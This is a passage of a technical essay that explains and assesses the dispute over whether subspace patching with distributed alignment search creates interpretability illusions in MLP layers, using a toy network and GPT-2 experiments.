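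The last row of the table shows another way to see the effect. Patching along the sum raises the output by 4, patching along the difference lowers it by 4, and patching both together leaves it unchanged. So we could also say that the first two units contain two signals that always cancel unless a patch changes only one of them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this observation into a general result. They prove that if we split an activation into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. The result is exact for a linear network like this one and an approximation for a real model. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts push the output back. For one pair of prompts, the largest effect of any single direction is

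½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. If Δ and w are at right angles, patching the whole activation does nothing, to this approximation, but the best single direction still has an effect of ½‖w‖‖Δ‖. This is the pattern we derived above.

In the toy network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole vector raises the output by 4, while patching the best single direction raises it by about 8.3. A search that only maximizes the effect would choose that direction, which mixes all three units and gives an output of 9.3 instead of 5.

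The search for a direction is therefore part of the problem. Patching along Δ is the same as patching the whole activation, so a method that picks the direction in which two prompts differ cannot produce an excess for that pair. Similarly, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that in language models, outside the IOI task, directions taken from the difference between average activations produced 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole activation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a related argument for its own method, which splits activations into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, without optimizing for the effect of a patch.

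### Why MLP layers should contain such pairs

The toy network was built with disconnected and dormant units, so it shows only that the effect is possible. Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP layers in real language models should often contain both disconnected and dormant directions.

Suppose an attention head writes a feature into the residual stream along a direction s, and a head several layers later reads it from there. An MLP layer between them plays no part in the task, but it also reads the stream, so its hidden activation still contains information about the feature.

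For a patch on this layer to imitate the feature, the layer must be able to write along s. Makelov and colleagues examined the smallest singular values of the down-projections in all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small and found nearly all of them well above zero, which indicates that the matrices have full rank. Each has fewer output dimensions than input dimensions, so full rank means that it can produce any vector in the residual stream. In particular, the hidden direction W⁺s, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, satisfies

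W(W⁺s) = s

So a direction that can write the feature must exist, whatever the layer normally does. This is proved from the full rank, which is measured. It does not follow that the direction is dormant. We would expect it to be nearly dormant if the layer plays no part in the task, but this has to be checked for each layer.

The patch also needs a disconnected direction along which the feature varies. The down-projection's large nullspace contains many disconnected directions, but the feature may not vary along any of them. If a flat boundary separates two groups of activations in the residual stream, the groups should remain separable after the up-projection, because it is linear and the rescaling before it is nearly linear, but the nonlinearity that follows could mix them.

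To test this, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. They took four activations at a time, formed two differences between them and computed the dot product of those differences, then recomputed it after applying the nonlinearity and keeping only the nullspace part. Across 250,000 such comparisons per layer, a linear fit between the two dot products had an r² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first. The nullspace part therefore keeps much of the activations' original geometry.

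They also proved that if these dot products were exactly proportional, any two groups separable before the nonlinearity would remain separable in the nullspace. Real activations satisfy this condition only approximately, so the proof makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't guarantee it for a particular feature.

Two further measurements support this. A linear regression on a layer's hidden activations predicted the residual stream's component along a randomly chosen direction, with an average R² of 0.71 on new data. Makelov and colleagues also planted an artificial feature by adding a random direction to the stream or subtracting it, and trained a classifier to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6 per cent of the time when the shift was 10 per cent of the stream vector's length, and 83 per cent of the time when it was 0.1 per cent. Both tests used the whole hidden activation,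 so, unlike the geometric test, they don't show that the information was in the nullspace.

Makelov and colleagues therefore conjecture that any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature is likely to contain a direction whose patching imitates that feature. The conditions for this don't depend on what the layer has learned, and in GPT-2 Small they found an effective direction even with random MLP weights. They also find it implausible that every such layer really takes part in the task, because earlier studies have usually traced a task to a few components. But those studies mostly patched whole components, which cannot reveal two signals that cancel inside a component, so this last argument is weaker than it looks.

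The conjecture also does not specify how large the effect would be. The pair of directions may exist in every layer, but the patch adds only (g/2)Wr to the layer's output, which could be negligible if the prompts differ little along n or if Wr is small.

Tanyel and Ayvaz have since measured how common excess effects are in the residual stream, rather than in the hidden activations of MLP layers. They trained DAS directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, across many tasks and six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of these places, the learned direction changed the answer significantly more than patching the whole activation did. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch to another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were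 small. The median was 4 per cent of the effect of changing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43 per cent.

These results support the general worry more than the specific argument about nullspaces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the attention weights at their original values, about three quarters of the total effect at those 4,300 places disappeared, so most of the effect came from changing which positions later attention heads attended to. The results also complicate advice from Makelov and colleagues, who recommend searching in the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it at a given position. A signal can still travel through other positions, so a learned direction at one position can have an effect that the model does not normally produce there.

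## Has the effect been found in real language models?

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 Small experiment is the more careful one. It uses the IOI task, for which other researchers had already worked out which parts of the model do what, so Makelov and colleagues could run DAS on a layer that seemed to play no part in the task and check whether the method still found a working direction.

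### The circuit for the IOI task

In the IOI task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John left the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with a circuit, a set of components that perform the task together. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They tested the explanation for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The results supported it but also pointed to gaps.

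Four of these heads, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero, here and below), write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal depends mainly on the position of the repeated name. In our sentence "John" is the second of the two names, so the signal steers later heads away from the second name. The name mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, receive the signal in their queries and so attend to "Mary". Since the position can only be first or second, a single direction could plausibly encode it.

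MLP layer 8 runs after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, so it can read the position signal from the residual stream, and anything it writes there will reach the name movers. But Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. By the argument of the previous section, we should therefore expect this layer to contain a direction that imitates the feature.

### Training and testing the directions

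Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train two directions at the last token, one in the hidden activation of MLP layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. They trained each direction to maximise the logit difference in favour of the name the model should output if the position signal came from the other prompt.

The data had 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, with half of each used for training and half for testing. Training used two sentence templates, and testing used a third. A direction therefore could not score well just by fitting particular names or wordings.

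The test patches ran between prompts that differed only in the order of the names:

- Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to
- Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to

The right answer to both prompts is "Mary". If we copy the position signal from the second prompt into the first, the name movers should avoid the first name, "Mary", and copy "John" instead. A successful patch therefore produces an answer that is wrong for both prompts, so it can't have worked by carrying the answer over from the other run.

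The main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before the patch)

Here the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". An FLDD of 0 per cent means that the patch left this difference unchanged, 100 per cent means that the patch reduced it to zero, and anything higher means that "John" now has the higher logit. Makelov and colleagues also reported accuracy, the share of patches that switched the answer to the repeated name.

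| Place | What they patched | FLDD (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | Whole hidden activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP layer 8 | Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP layer 8 | Its rowspace part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP layer 8 | Its nullspace part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream | Its rowspace part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
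| Residual stream | Its nullspace part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

### The direction in the MLP layer

On the test prompts, the logit difference averaged about 3.3 before any patch, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". If a patch along the learned MLP direction removes 46.7 per cent of this difference, the odds fall to about 6 to 1. The model still predicts "Mary" at those odds, which is why the accuracy is only 4.2 per cent.

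Whether this effect is large is disputed. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer alone, though three components with an effect of this size would. Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, later argued that the effect is not large, but one of their own results supports the point about single components. They trained a direction on each attention head of layer 8 separately and got an accuracy of zero every time, even for the two heads that belong to the circuit. Accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish those two heads from the MLP layer.

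The rowspace comparison tests where the effect comes from. If the direction worked because the down-projection reads the position signal along it, we could drop the nullspace part and lose nothing. Instead the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. (The nullspace part alone has to score zero, so that row only confirms the algebra.)

We can estimate how much the nullspace contributes. The learned direction had a nullspace part of length 0.65 and a rowspace part of length 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts for the strongest effect. Call the corresponding directions of length 1 n and r, as before. If the two prompts also differ a little along r, a patch along the learned direction moves the activation along r by

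0.75 × (0.65 × gap along n + 0.75 × gap along r)

A patch along r alone moves the activation by only the gap along r. If the FLDD is proportional to this movement, the patch along the learned direction must move the activation 46.7/13.5 ≈ 3.5 times as far along r. This implies that the prompts differ about six times as much along n as along r, and that the difference along n supplies about 84 per cent of the learned direction's effect. The estimate is rough because attention does not respond quite proportionally, but it agrees with Makelov and colleagues' plots of the activations, in which the nullspace part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the rowspace part did. The direction r is therefore close to dormant, but not perfectly so.

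Patching the whole hidden activation tests whether the layer as a whole passes on the position signal. It does not seem to, since the patch made the model slightly *more* confident in "Mary", with an FLDD of −8 per cent. The learned direction contributes 46.7 points, so by the additive rule of Tanyel and Ayvaz, which holds approximately in a real model, the rest of the activation would have to contribute about −55.

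Patching a whole activation cannot distinguish an idle layer from one whose strong signals cancel. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured what the layer writes into the residual stream along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Without a patch, this output depended only weakly on the order of the names, but patching along the learned direction made the dependence strong and reversed its sign. The patch made the layer write something it does not write on ordinary IOI prompts.

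### The direction in the residual stream

The same method, on the same task, also found a direction that the model does seem to use. In the residual stream after layer 8, the learned direction had an FLDD of 140.7 per cent and switched the answer in about three quarters of cases. The FLDD of its rowspace part was nearly as high, at 127.5 per cent.

"Rowspace" needs a different definition here, because later components don't all read the residual stream through a single matrix. Makelov and colleagues checked and found that every direction in the stream is read by at least one later head. They instead used the query matrices of the three main name movers, which together read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The rowspace part is the component within those 192 dimensions, and the nullspace part is the rest.

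This makes the comparison looser than the one for the MLP layer. The nullspace part of the residual direction still scored 13.9 per cent, so it isn't disconnected, presumably because other heads read it. Even so, the result was not guaranteed, because a random direction would have about half its length within the 192 dimensions, whereas the learned one had 91 per cent of its length there.

A second check finds a direction without using DAS. The name movers' attention scores depend almost linearly on the stream, so one can compute the direction that most shifts their attention from one name to the other. Makelov and colleagues took this gradient for the three heads and averaged it over many prompts. The result was close to the direction that DAS had learned from the model's answers alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Identical directions score 1, and two random directions in this space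 would score around 0.03. Patching along the gradient direction also worked, with an FLDD of 111.5 per cent and an accuracy of 45.1 per cent.

They also compared the learned direction with the output of each attention head and MLP layer on ordinary IOI prompts, to find which components write to it. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution differed between the two name orders, and MLP layer 8 did not write to the direction. On ordinary web text, the direction was active at words where a repeated name was likely to come next, although the evidence for this comes from selected examples.

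In the table, the learned residual direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. Makelov and colleagues don't treat this as a warning sign, but by the additive rule the rest of the stream must reduce the effect by about 17 points. Their training objective, a logit difference, may explain this. Tanyel and Ayvaz class it among the objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect, and they show that such objectives select directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole activation. So an excess over the whole activation does not by itself distinguish the two directions in this experiment. They differ in the size of the excess, which is about an eighth of the direction's effect in the residual stream and larger than the direction's effect in the MLP layer.

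### Is one direction too few, or the layer special?

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 dimensions, because the MLP layer might represent the position in a larger subspace that a single direction captures poorly. The learned MLP subspace did a little better than the single direction, with an FLDD of 62 per cent and an accuracy of 13 per cent.

They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its rowspace and nullspace parts and patched all 200 resulting directions together. This larger subspace contains the original one, so the patch replaces everything the first patch did. If the original subspace held the position signal, we would expect the larger patch to work at least about as well. Instead, the FLDD fell to 17 per cent and the accuracy to 2 per cent. Once the two parts are separate directions, a difference in the nullspace can no longer shift the activation in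 the rowspace. The same operation made little difference in the residual stream, where the FLDD went from 190 to 200 per cent and the accuracy from 89 to 86 per cent.

The random-weights check addresses a different worry, that Wang and colleagues might simply have missed a real contribution from MLP layer 8. It went as follows:

1. Draw random weights and biases for an MLP layer, scaled so that its outputs are as large as those of the real layer 8.
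2. Feed this random layer the same residual stream, and train a DAS direction on its hidden activation.
3. Leave the real layer in place, and add to its output only the *change* that the patch causes in the random layer's output.

The third step is there because replacing the layer outright with a random one might have ruined the model's text. The direction found this way reduced the logit difference more than the direction in the real layer did.

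I find this the most telling of the checks. DAS finds a working direction even in a random layer, which has learned nothing about names, so finding one in a trained layer at this point in the model is no evidence that the layer has learned anything about them. The check doesn't show that the real layer 8 plays no part in the task. For that we still depend on the component-level work of Wang and colleagues and on the whole-activation patch.

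Makelov and colleagues also tested how well DAS could do by overfitting. They trained it separately for every layer, on prompts with one template and only two names, and expected to find working directions in every layer. The directions scored much higher on the training prompts than on the full test set. But the effect was strongest at layer 8, high in the neighbouring layers, and never large in the others. This fits the explanation, which requires a layer between the heads that write a feature and the heads that read it. It also shows that the problem is limited, at least in this task, because DAS could not produce a strong direction in every layer.

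### Facts in GPT-2 XL

The second experiment concerns factual recall. Makelov and colleagues took the first 1,000 records of CounterFact and kept those that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. They sampled five pairs of facts from each relation that had at least five facts left, which gave 40 pairs across 8 relations. A pair might consist of the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

For each pair, they patched the hidden activation of one MLP layer at the last subject token from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt, to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained a separate direction for each pair to maximise the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", and repeated this at layers throughout the model.

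The result was similar to the one for IOI but more extreme. Patching along the learned directions very often changed the model's answer. Removing the nullspace part eliminated the effect, whereas more than a quarter of it survived in the IOI experiment. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the two logits.

In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2024 with Atticus Geiger of the DAS group as a co-author, Makelov and colleagues add a measurement of what the nullspace part contains. Its cosine similarity with the difference between the two subjects' activations was about 0.9. This limits the similarity of the rowspace part, which is at right angles to it, to

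√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

and they give a value of about 0.4. So the nullspace part was nearly a copy of whatever distinguished the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum in that layer, and the rowspace part supplied a way to influence the answer.

I would put less weight on this experiment than on the first, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction, with its thousands of adjustable numbers, to a single pair of prompts and tested it on that same pair. Success was close to guaranteed because, as we saw in the previous section, some direction will have an effect for a single pair even if the whole activation has none, provided that the activations differ and the output responds to the layer at all. Makelov and colleagues note in the ICLR version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, and the developers of DAS objected to this design in particular.

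The other reason is that we don't know that these layers do nothing. In the IOI task, earlier work gave independent grounds for thinking that MLP layer 8 was outside the circuit. But the middle MLP layers at the last subject token are where Meng and colleagues think GPT-2 XL recalls facts, even though restoring a single MLP output had little effect in their traces too. Patching one whole layer could have a negligible effect because the layer contributes nothing to recall, or because it contributes only a tenth of it.

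The finding that patching loses its effect without the nullspace part is harder to dismiss. It means that the learned directions did not work by transferring a difference that affects the down-projection's output, whatever these layers contribute to recall. The experiment therefore shows that one can change a fact by patching a direction without finding how the model stores it, and Makelov and colleagues use this to connect subspace patching with ROME.

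### Have other groups found the same thing?

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the IOI experiment for their reply, using the same model and the prompt generator released by Makelov and colleagues. They trained each direction on 200 pairs of prompts and again tested it on an unseen template. The accuracy was 4 per cent for the hidden activation of MLP layer 8 and 70 per cent for the residual stream, compared with 4.2 and 74.8 per cent in the original experiment.

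They also trained directions at other points within layer 8, which indicates where the position signal enters the stream. Accuracy was about 11 per cent for the stream entering the layer, 48 per cent for the output of the attention block and 69 per cent for the stream leaving the layer. It was zero for both the input and the output of the MLP. These results agree well with the circuit described by Wang and colleagues, in which attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the signal and the MLP adds nothing.

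But the replication leaves out the tests that matter most for the dispute. Wu and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results cannot confirm the FLDD of 46.7 per cent, and they did not patch the rowspace and nullspace parts separately. Their closest test patched the direction in the MLP's output, where the down-projection has already removed the nullspace part. Accuracy there was zero, as Makelov and colleagues would predict, but this was a small drop from 4 per cent.

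For newer models, the nearest evidence comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz. Besides the residual stream results described earlier, they tested DAS on the final layer's output at the last token. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to logits follow, so patching the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. In fourteen models, DAS directions trained with cross-entropy, its usual objective, had a far larger effect than that. On a film review task, for example, the directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the prompt in six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, most of the excess disappeared.

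This confirms in a good range of models that patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. It doesn't confirm the explanation based on MLP layers, because the excess appears even though no MLP or attention layer comes after the patched activation, so the patch has no unused pathway to activate. Perhaps what Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layer 8 is one case of a more general pattern, where any search for a direction with a large effect will combine a direction that varies across inputs with one that influences the output.

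No group appears to have repeated the rowspace test on the MLP layers of a model larger or newer than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. Some later researchers have taken the finding as a reason to avoid those layers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, for instance, cites and follows the recommendation to patch the residual stream. This is sensible, but the conjecture about MLP layers in general still rests on two GPT-2 models and a mathematical argument.

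## What did the authors of distributed alignment search reply?

In their reply, Wu and colleagues agreed that the effect should be common in MLP layers between two components that communicate. They objected to the test for detecting it, to the word "illusion", and to the evidence from GPT-2.

### Does the test reject the right answer?

A direction passes the critics' test if patching its rowspace part alone still works. Wu and colleagues tried this test on the critics' own toy network, and the third hidden unit, which supposedly carries the signal, seemed to fail.

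The network's output weights are (0, 2, 1), so its rowspace is the line through that vector. The third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a rowspace part and a nullspace part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

In the same two runs as before, the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5. The hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with the rowspace part is 0.8. The patch therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching the whole third unit raises it to 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the critics' method can reject an explanation that the critics consider correct.

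But this calculation skips a step. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and the rowspace part has a length of only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the subspace that this part spans, so we have to rescale it first. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch adds

(4/√5) × (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (0, 1.6, 0.8)

The hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The third unit passes after all.

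Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the critics' code does rescale the two parts. They expect the rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but it removes the illusion. Leaving out the rescaling multiplies the effect of a patch by the squared length of the direction, which is 0.2 here, and this accounts for the whole drop from 5 to 1.8.

The corrected test still can't distinguish the two directions. The table compares the third unit with the toy network's "illusory" direction, which is the sum of the first two units. We calculated all the figures except the 1.8 and the outputs for the whole directions.

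| Direction | Output, whole direction | Output, rowspace part not rescaled | Output, rowspace part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Sum of the first two units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The rowspace is a single line, so every direction that can affect the output has the same rowspace part after rescaling and therefore passes the test. Without rescaling, the "illusory" direction does better than the correct one. Wu and colleagues were right that the test fails on the critics' own example, although it fails by accepting too many directions.

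The test fails because the toy layer outputs only one number. Suppose the layer instead passes on the second and third units separately, and a later step adds twice the second to the third. The network still copies its input, but the layer's nullspace now contains only the first unit. The third unit lies entirely in the rowspace, so patching its rowspace part gives 5. The rowspace part of the sum is the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so patching it leaves the output at 1. The test then distinguishes the two directions, as Makelov and colleagues intended.

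A real MLP layer is more like this second version, because the down-projection in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers. But the hidden units are the same in both versions of the toy network, so the result changed only because we moved the end of the layer. The original problem would return if we asked instead what can reach the final output.

The scaling error does not affect the main experiment on GPT-2 Small, where keeping only the rowspace part cut the FLDD from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. The critics' code rescales the parts, so the 13.5 per cent figure should already be right. If it were not, rescaling the rowspace part, which had a length of 0.75, would raise the figure to roughly 13.5/0.75² = 24 per cent, still only about half of the original effect.

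### Is a difference in the nullspace suspicious?

The toy example illustrates a more general objection. Let Δ be the difference between two activations, and write the patched direction as v = v₀ + v₁, with v₀ in the nullspace of the down-projection W and v₁ in its rowspace. The patch changes the layer's output by

(v₀·Δ)Wv₁ + (v₁·Δ)Wv₁

Wu and colleagues identify the supposed illusion with the first term and describe it as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". The term is zero only if the direction has no nullspace part or the two prompts do not differ along that part, and they see no reason to expect either. Earlier computation determines which activations occur on real inputs, and in the toy network these are the points (x, 0, x). Such points need not be at right angles to the nullspace of the next step, so faithful directions will usually have a nullspace part too.

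In the toy network, for example, patching the third unit raises the output by 4, and 3.2 of that (80 per cent) comes from the first term. For the "illusory" direction the share is 60 per cent. We estimated a share of about 84 per cent for the learned MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, only slightly more than for the toy network's correct unit. A large contribution from the nullspace is therefore not enough to discredit a direction.

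The rowspace test instead measures whether the rowspace part of a direction works without the nullspace part. In GPT-2 Small, the rowspace part on its own kept about nine tenths of the effect for the residual stream direction, but less than a third for the MLP direction. The prompts differ considerably along the useful part of the residual direction and very little along the useful part of the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues' geometric argument does not account for this difference, though it does show that the difference is one of degree.

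Their argument also has a gap. They write that interchange interventions operate by construction on the set of activations that real inputs produce. The patched-in values come from that set, but combining part of one activation with the rest of another generally produces a vector outside it. This happened in the toy network even when we patched the third unit, so a patch isn't justified just because it follows the natural variation in the data.

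Makelov and colleagues accept that calling something an illusion requires some idea of the true explanation, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. They do not rule out that MLP layer 8 contains two signals that cancel each other out, since researchers have found whole attention heads that work against the answer other heads support. They still think the layer more likely plays no part in the IOI task, because close cancellation between strong signals is probably rare and because DAS also found a working direction in a layer with random weights.

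The random-weights result seems to me the hardest for Wu and colleagues to answer, and their reply does not discuss it. They could respond that the patch still shows a real way to influence the model. They say they would regard well-supported examples as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". That view is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, and for that purpose the patch is not an illusion. But a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" or "John" in an ordinary run would draw the wrong conclusion from the same patch.

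### Rotating the toy network

There is a deeper problem with calling one of the toy network's directions illusory, and Makelov and colleagues raise it themselves in an appendix. We can describe a hidden layer of three numbers using any three directions at right angles. They replace the original units with these:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2

d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6

d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

The direction d₁ is the sum that looked illusory before. We rewrite the network by taking the dot product of each new direction with the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and with the output weights (0, 2, 1).

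| Direction | Value on input x | Output weight | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | x | 0 | Disconnected |
| Second unit | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| Third unit | x | 1 | Carries the signal |
| d₁ | 0.71x | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| d₂ | −1.22x | 0 | Disconnected |
| d₃ | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The two halves of the table describe the same network, and both give an output of x. In the second description, d₁ plays the role of the third unit. The old third unit is now −0.82d₂ + 0.58d₃, which mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one and has no component along d₁. Someone who started from the second description would say that patching the third unit works only by activating a dormant pathway.

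Wu and colleagues make the same point with a different rotation, which keeps the third unit and turns the first two into their sum and difference. The output then becomes

x − x + x

with the terms coming from the sum, the difference and the third unit. Changing x to 5 in the first term alone gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and changing it in the third term alone gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. The two terms are interchangeable, so no experiment that looks only at the output can show which of them really carries the input.

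Patching several terms together can still reveal more. If the first and third terms were only backups for each other, changing both should give 5, but it gives 5 − 1 + 5 = 9. The result reveals the negative term between them, but it gives no reason to prefer either positive term. Wu and colleagues accept that intervening on more of the hidden units can rule out some descriptions. But they expect several fully correct ones to remain in a complex model, especially when the hypothesis is much simpler than the network. They don't consider this a defect of DAS, because causal abstraction, the theory behind it, guarantees only that a hypothesis matches the network's behaviour under a given set of interventions.

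Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. In the preprint, they call the distinction between its directions artificial and say they use it only for exposition. They go a little further in a diagram caption in the ICLR version, where they say that once patching extends to arbitrary subspaces, the rotated network must be considered analytically identical to the original.

Makelov and colleagues argue that GPT-2 Small is different because the directions lie in different components. To swap their roles, a rotation would have to mix the outputs of the attention heads that write the position signal with the activations of neurons in MLP layer 8. They think this would give a more complicated and less principled explanation, because attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different things. For example, heads do much of the manipulation of names and other text within a prompt, whereas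 MLP layers seem to help recall facts and common word pairs. They admit that calling the MLP direction illusory would be much harder to justify if such mixtures were allowed.

This is a reasonable boundary because the architecture computes attention and MLP outputs in separate steps, so a direction that mixes the two would not correspond to the output of either. But the argument does little to settle disputes within a component. The search for subspaces began from the idea that individual neurons are not the natural units of an MLP layer. If a layer does take part in a task, we can't use its boundary to determine which of two rotated descriptions of its activity is right.

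### Is 4 per cent a failure or a contribution?

The learned MLP direction switched GPT-2 Small's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues compare this result with the model's 91.6 per cent accuracy on the IOI task, and with IIA of around 85 per cent in their own work on Alpaca, even in demanding tests on unfamiliar data. They interpret this result as a failure to find any relevant structure. This is a good practical defence of DAS, since a researcher who applied their standard would not have reported that MLP layer 8 carries the position of the names.

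They also distrust the FLDD, because it can be large when nothing of interest has changed. For example, if a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the rest of the probability, the logit difference falls from 0.020 to 0.010. The FLDD is then about 50 per cent, although the model's answer stays the same and the probability barely changes.

The example is correct, but it doesn't resemble the IOI data. In that data, the patch cut the odds for the right name from 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. If we again ignore all other words, the name's probability fell from 0.96 to 0.85, about 11 percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point in the example.

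Wu and colleagues add that the FLDD correlates poorly with accuracy. But the two measures give the same ranking of the eleven patches for which Makelov and colleagues report both, apart from three patches tied at zero accuracy. The relationship isn't linear. Every patch with an FLDD below 50 per cent has an accuracy below 5 per cent, and every patch above 100 per cent has an accuracy between 40 and 75 per cent. We would expect this, because a change affects accuracy only when it is large enough to reverse the answer.

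Wu and colleagues closely reproduced the critics' accuracies for the residual stream and the MLP layer. Those accuracies don't show which attention heads supply the signal, so Wu and colleagues also trained a direction on the outputs of the layer 8 heads, leaving out a different head each time. Accuracy fell most when they left out head 6 or head 10. In layer 7, heads 3 and 9 were among those that mattered most. These are the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, so DAS recovered a known part of the circuit.

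But each of these heads scored zero on its own, and a direction trained on heads 6 and 10 together stayed below 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads. They may be right, but if we held head 6 to the standard they apply to the MLP layer, we would have to dismiss it.

Wu and colleagues also interpret a low score more generously elsewhere in the same paper. In that experiment, they looked for the identity of the correct name rather than its position. Patching the complete outputs of the attention heads never produced the expected name, whereas patching a subspace learned by DAS did so 13 per cent of the time. They present this as DAS finding new alignments that ordinary patching misses. They may be right, because patching the complete outputs also brings over unrelated information that could spoil the answer. But the critics warn about exactly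 this pattern, where a learned subspace works and the whole activation does not, and Wu and colleagues report no test to distinguish the two possibilities.

Neither measure seems adequate by itself. The DAS papers mostly claim that a subspace controls the answer, and accuracy is suitable for testing that. A continuous measure is more useful for a component that is one of several contributors. Wu and colleagues say they are open to measures other than accuracy, including ones based on logit differences.

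### What can one learn from a single pair of facts?

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. In that experiment, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why they would not endorse this design.

The first reason is that a single pair of facts makes the hypothesis trivial. DAS always searches for a variable in some proposed algorithm, and if the pair is the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the algorithm just returns the answer that goes with the Colosseum. Any model that can correctly output the Colosseum's location will fit this description in some way, so we learn nothing from a good fit about how the model recalls locations. The second reason is overfitting. A direction trained on this pair would probably not work for the Taj Mahal. Because DAS has learned parameters, one should test it on examples outside its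 training set, as with any other machine learning model.

I think overfitting is the main explanation. A model that can answer "Rome" must represent the answer somewhere, so the hypothesis is trivial, but that does not explain why DAS found working directions even in layers where patching the whole activation did almost nothing.

The critics' two experiments are consistent with the ICLR version's remark that the effect seems strongest with overfitting. The critics tested the MLP direction for the IOI task on unseen prompts and found a real effect, but a much weaker one than for the directions for facts. Overfitting can therefore enlarge the effect, but it is not the only cause.

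A fairer experiment on facts would train on many landmarks and test on others. It would probably need more than one direction, because a single direction holds only one number and there are many cities to represent. Wu and colleagues used a 20-dimensional subspace when they searched for the identity of the right name in the IOI task. They also limited the possible answers in training and testing to 20 names, because they thought DAS was likely to overfit to names it had seen. Testing on new sentences with familiar answers is better than testing on the training pair itself, but it does not show that the subspace represents names in general. Even the method's developers seem to have found this kind of generalisation difficult.

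### What can plots of activations show?

Makelov and colleagues also supported their explanation with plots in which the nullspace part of the MLP direction separated the two name orders better than the rowspace part. Wu and colleagues object that such plots show only correlations. They cite an earlier study, which several of them worked on, that evaluated GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. In that study, some neurons were strongly correlated with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used it.

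This is true, but it is a weaker objection to the critics than it may seem. Their own claim is that the nullspace contains information with no effect on the output, and they prove the lack of effect from the weights. For the rowspace part, they need to show that it barely varies between the prompts and that changing it would alter the answer. A plot of activations is the right evidence for the first. For the second, they have interventions, including the patch along the full direction, which made the MLP layer write a position signal that it does not normally write.

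The plots are not the only evidence, and they mainly help explain why patching the rowspace part alone has so little effect. If they were the only evidence, the objection would be decisive.

### From forum post to conference paper

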